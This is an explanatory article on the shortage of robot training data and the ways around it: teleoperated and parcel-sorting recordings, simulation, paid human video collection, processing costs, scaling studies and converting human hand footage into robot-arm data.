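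### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings he knew of in August 2025 held about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a robot data set as large as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years to collect.

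The first figure is easy to check. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are about 12 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need 91,000 years to finish them. The comparison rests on more doubtful assumptions:

- An hour of robot recording carries as much information as an hour of reading. If one second of video counts as 30 tokens, as Epoch AI assumed, a year of recording is about 950 million tokens and the gap shrinks to about 16,000-fold.
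- The robot has to learn everything from robot data. In practice many developers start from a model that already knows language and objects from the web. Wang and colleagues, for example, built theirs on one of Alibaba's Qwen models.
- Collection continues at the same speed, which it did not.

Goldberg's remedy was to put robots to work at narrow jobs and save what they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, had collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sorted 100 million parcels. That is about 200,000 hours, according to the notice for his talk at MIT LIDS, or about seven seconds per parcel. The data set is 20 times the size of Physical Intelligence's, but nearly all of it comes from handling parcels, and Goldberg stresses that a general robot needs data from varied tasks, objects and places. He hopes companies can expand from one skill to the next, as Ambi did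 from sorting packages to stacking them.

### Simulation

A simulator can produce both the video and the motor commands without an operator. Goldberg accepts that this works for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. He considers it unreliable for handling objects, because the result depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the shape of soft materials. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

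Measurements support him. The newsletter *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes GAUGE, a test that compared three physics simulators with real recorded movements in 14 task families. No simulator was accurate across all 14, and the largest errors came from sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solid objects.

Developers use simulation anyway. More than half of the 6,565 hours in Wang and colleagues' robot training set came from InternData, a simulated collection. The team did not test those hours separately, so their results do not show how much the simulated data contributed.

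### Recording people instead of robots

Data sets grew fastest when companies stopped using robots to collect the data. In November 2025, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported that the robotics company Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 more every week. By April 2026, it had passed half a million hours. The November announcement compared this data with other robot data sets, but Generalist later explained that the training set contained no robot data. People had recorded it while wearing low-cost devices, which *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* describes as pincers that capture small hand movements and images.

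Others film from a camera on the worker's head. In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model trained on more than a million hours of such first-person video. NVIDIA has a data set of the same size. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, reports that the company released a tenth of it in November, with head and hand tracking.

| Collection | Hours | What it records | Access |
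|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | 511 | people steering robot arms | open |
| AgiBot World | 2,404 | people steering humanoid robots | open |
| Physical Intelligence | over 10,000 | robots | private |
| Ambi Robotics | about 200,000 | robots sorting parcels | private |
| Generalist | over 500,000 | people wearing pincers | private |
| NVIDIA Human-1M | 1 million | people, with hands tracked | 100,000 hours open |
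| Dyna Robotics | over 1 million | people, first-person video | private |

General-purpose robot recordings only roughly doubled from Physical Intelligence's data set to a later one of 20,000 hours, while recordings of people grew from a few thousand hours in older research collections to a million.

People are cheap to film because they are often already working. The Chinese report *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a garment factory that pays its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.40) to wear a camera. Mifeng, a data company that grew out of the robot maker AgiBot, pays a base rate of 20 yuan per usable hour. Renting the equipment costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so a person who recorded two usable hours could spend nearly all of the day's pay on rent. In America, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), the start-up Memories.ai has opened a platform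 for gig workers to film themselves, and its customers include three leading AI laboratories.

Preparing the footage costs more than recording it. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who estimated that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to record and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. At those rates, recording and preparing a million hours would cost roughly $85 million to $115 million. 易 gives a sale price of only 100 to 300 yuan an hour for data recorded without a robot, so vendors probably sell much of it with less preparation. Lorica (2026), in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*, argues that robotics has found a pipeline but still lacks a ready-made body of data. Dyna, for example, had to raise its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week.

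The Chinese retailer JD plans to collect 10 million hours within two years from up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each. That would be about 1,100 years, or about 1% of Goldberg's figure. Collecting the full 100,000 years at the expert's prices would cost $75 billion to $100 billion, about as much as Depue expects laboratories to spend on all outside data in 2030.

### Do more hours make better robots?

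Several groups have measured the effect of more data by pre-training the same model on different amounts and testing it on the same tasks. For robot data, *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports an average score of 0.28 out of 1 without pre-training, 0.47 after 100,000 demonstrations and 0.58 after a million. The shortfall from a perfect score follows a power law, as a language model's loss does, and ten times the data removed about a fifth of it. On that curve, a score of 0.9 would take another six tenfold increases, which is more data than anyone could collect.

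In the 20,000-hour study, success on 25 tasks also rose steadily from 3,000 hours upwards, and the trend was similar on all three types of robot.

Generalist fitted a power law to its pincer recordings, relating the amount of pre-training data to a model's error in predicting the next action on a task it had practised after pre-training. In its blind comparisons on real robots, where every model had the same 5.6 hours of practice data, more pre-training raised the success rate. The highest rates, up to 99%, appeared only when Generalist also used all 550 hours of practice data for the task. Models with a billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from extra data, while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

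Generalist's next model, GEN-1, succeeded 99% of the time on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), using about an hour of robot data for each. GEN-0 had averaged 64%, and a version with no pre-training 19%. The gap between 19% and 99% is good evidence for pre-training. The rise from 64% to 99% is weaker evidence for the effect of data, because Generalist also added computing power and new training methods. The company acknowledges that other tasks did not reach 99%.

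Dyna tested the widest range of hours for first-person video. It kept the later robot training fixed and changed only the hours of human video, according to the summary in *ZEGO* (2026).

| Hours of human video | Average score on 14 tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 28% |
| 100,000 | 45% |
| 1 million | 53% |

Dyna describes the improvement as smooth and without plateaus. Successive tenfold increases in data added 8, 17 and 8 points, but four measurements cannot show whether the curve is starting to flatten. Success rates on individual tasks can also jump. The newsletter reports that turning a key in a lockbox failed every time with up to 100,000 hours of data and succeeded 90% of the time with a million. It also notes that the rise to 80–90% in Dyna's publicity is for a single manufacturing task. Dyna scored its own tests and released neither the model nor the data.

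Smaller studies also found that results improve with more data. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) reports a log-linear law from 20,854 hours of video, meaning that each tenfold increase brought a similar gain. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found the same pattern in success rates from 100 to 50,000 hours, and everything needed to repeat the work is public. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) describes a controlled test on four real tasks, with the robot data and the number of training steps held constant. Results improved with each of four increases in hours, up to 7,831. With 20 trials per task, though, a single lucky attempt changes that task's success rate by five percentage points.

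Researchers still disagree about whether an hour of human video is as useful as an hour of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) compares the two in the same model and finds that the gains from robot data level off sooner, and that human video helps more in unfamiliar conditions. *ActiveMimic* (2026), from the same month, states that models pre-trained on human video have consistently done worse than those pre-trained on robot data. It attributes this to head movement, because people turn to look at what they are doing and a model that ignores this misses part of the skill. Training the model to also predict camera movement brought it level with the best models pre-trained on robot data.

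Variety may matter more than the number of recordings. *Teach and Grow* (2026), reviewing the existing scaling laws, notes that new environments and objects often helped more than additional recordings of the same conditions. Generalist drew a similar conclusion from eight versions of its data.

Robots need far more data to learn delicate tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) tested peg insertion, stacking and ball rolling, using demonstrations generated by software. The logarithm of the data needed rose in proportion to 1/(P − c), where P is the error that the task tolerates and c is a constant for each task. As P shrinks towards c, the amount of data needed grows without limit.

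### Turning hands into grippers

Wang and colleagues edited human video until it looked like robot data, starting with about 1,940 hours of first-person footage.

1. Software tracks 21 points on each hand. The gripper's position is halfway between the thumb tip and a blend of the index and middle fingertips, and the distance between the two sets how wide it opens.
2. The footage plays at 25% to 60% of its original speed, because people move faster than steered robots.
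3. SAM 3, the Meta model that outlines objects from a phrase, finds the person's arms, and another program erases them and fills in the background.
4. The software looks for a place to stand the robot from which it can reach every point, calculates its joint angles and draws it into the scene.
5. Filters remove collisions and impossible movements, and a vision-language model rejects clips that do not match their instruction.

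They repeated this for 15 robot arms and got 18,561 hours. That is much less new data than it seems, because it is the same 1,237 hours of human activity shown with 15 different arms. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes another conversion that produced 2,646 hours, about 220 for each arm.

The extra copies helped only a little. In a simulated test with changed backgrounds, lighting and clutter, a model pre-trained on unconverted human video succeeded 28.1% of the time. Converting the footage for one arm raised this to 31.7%, and using all 15 arms raised it to 33.5%. Adding the original video to the 15 versions raised it to 37.3%, a bigger gain than the 14 extra arms gave.

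Training on equal parts robot data and converted footage, instead of robot data alone, raised success in the same test from 50.9% to 53.5%. Success with unfamiliar objects rose from 29% to 40%. All these models trained on the same number of examples, so the gains came from the mixture. But on the Franka, a common robot arm, success fell from 7.0% to 5.3%.

Conversion also loses information. A two-jaw gripper cannot reproduce the finer movements of five fingers. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that filling in the background can alter the object or the spot where the hand touched it, and that tracking errors can put the robot in the wrong position relative to the object. Editing also cannot recover the force of the grip, because the video never recorded it.

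Tests on a real two-armed robot were encouraging but small. Wang and colleagues gave it five jobs, such as folding a towel and inserting screws, with 20 teleoperated demonstrations of each. They also filmed about seven minutes of people handling objects in each scene and converted the footage. The model that used converted footage in both pre-training and practice scored best on all five jobs. Its largest leads were 14 points out of 100 on putting blocks in a drawer and 13 on inserting screws. Scores included partial credit, and each came from only 20 attempts, so the lead on any one job could be luck, but luck is much less likely to explain leads on all five.
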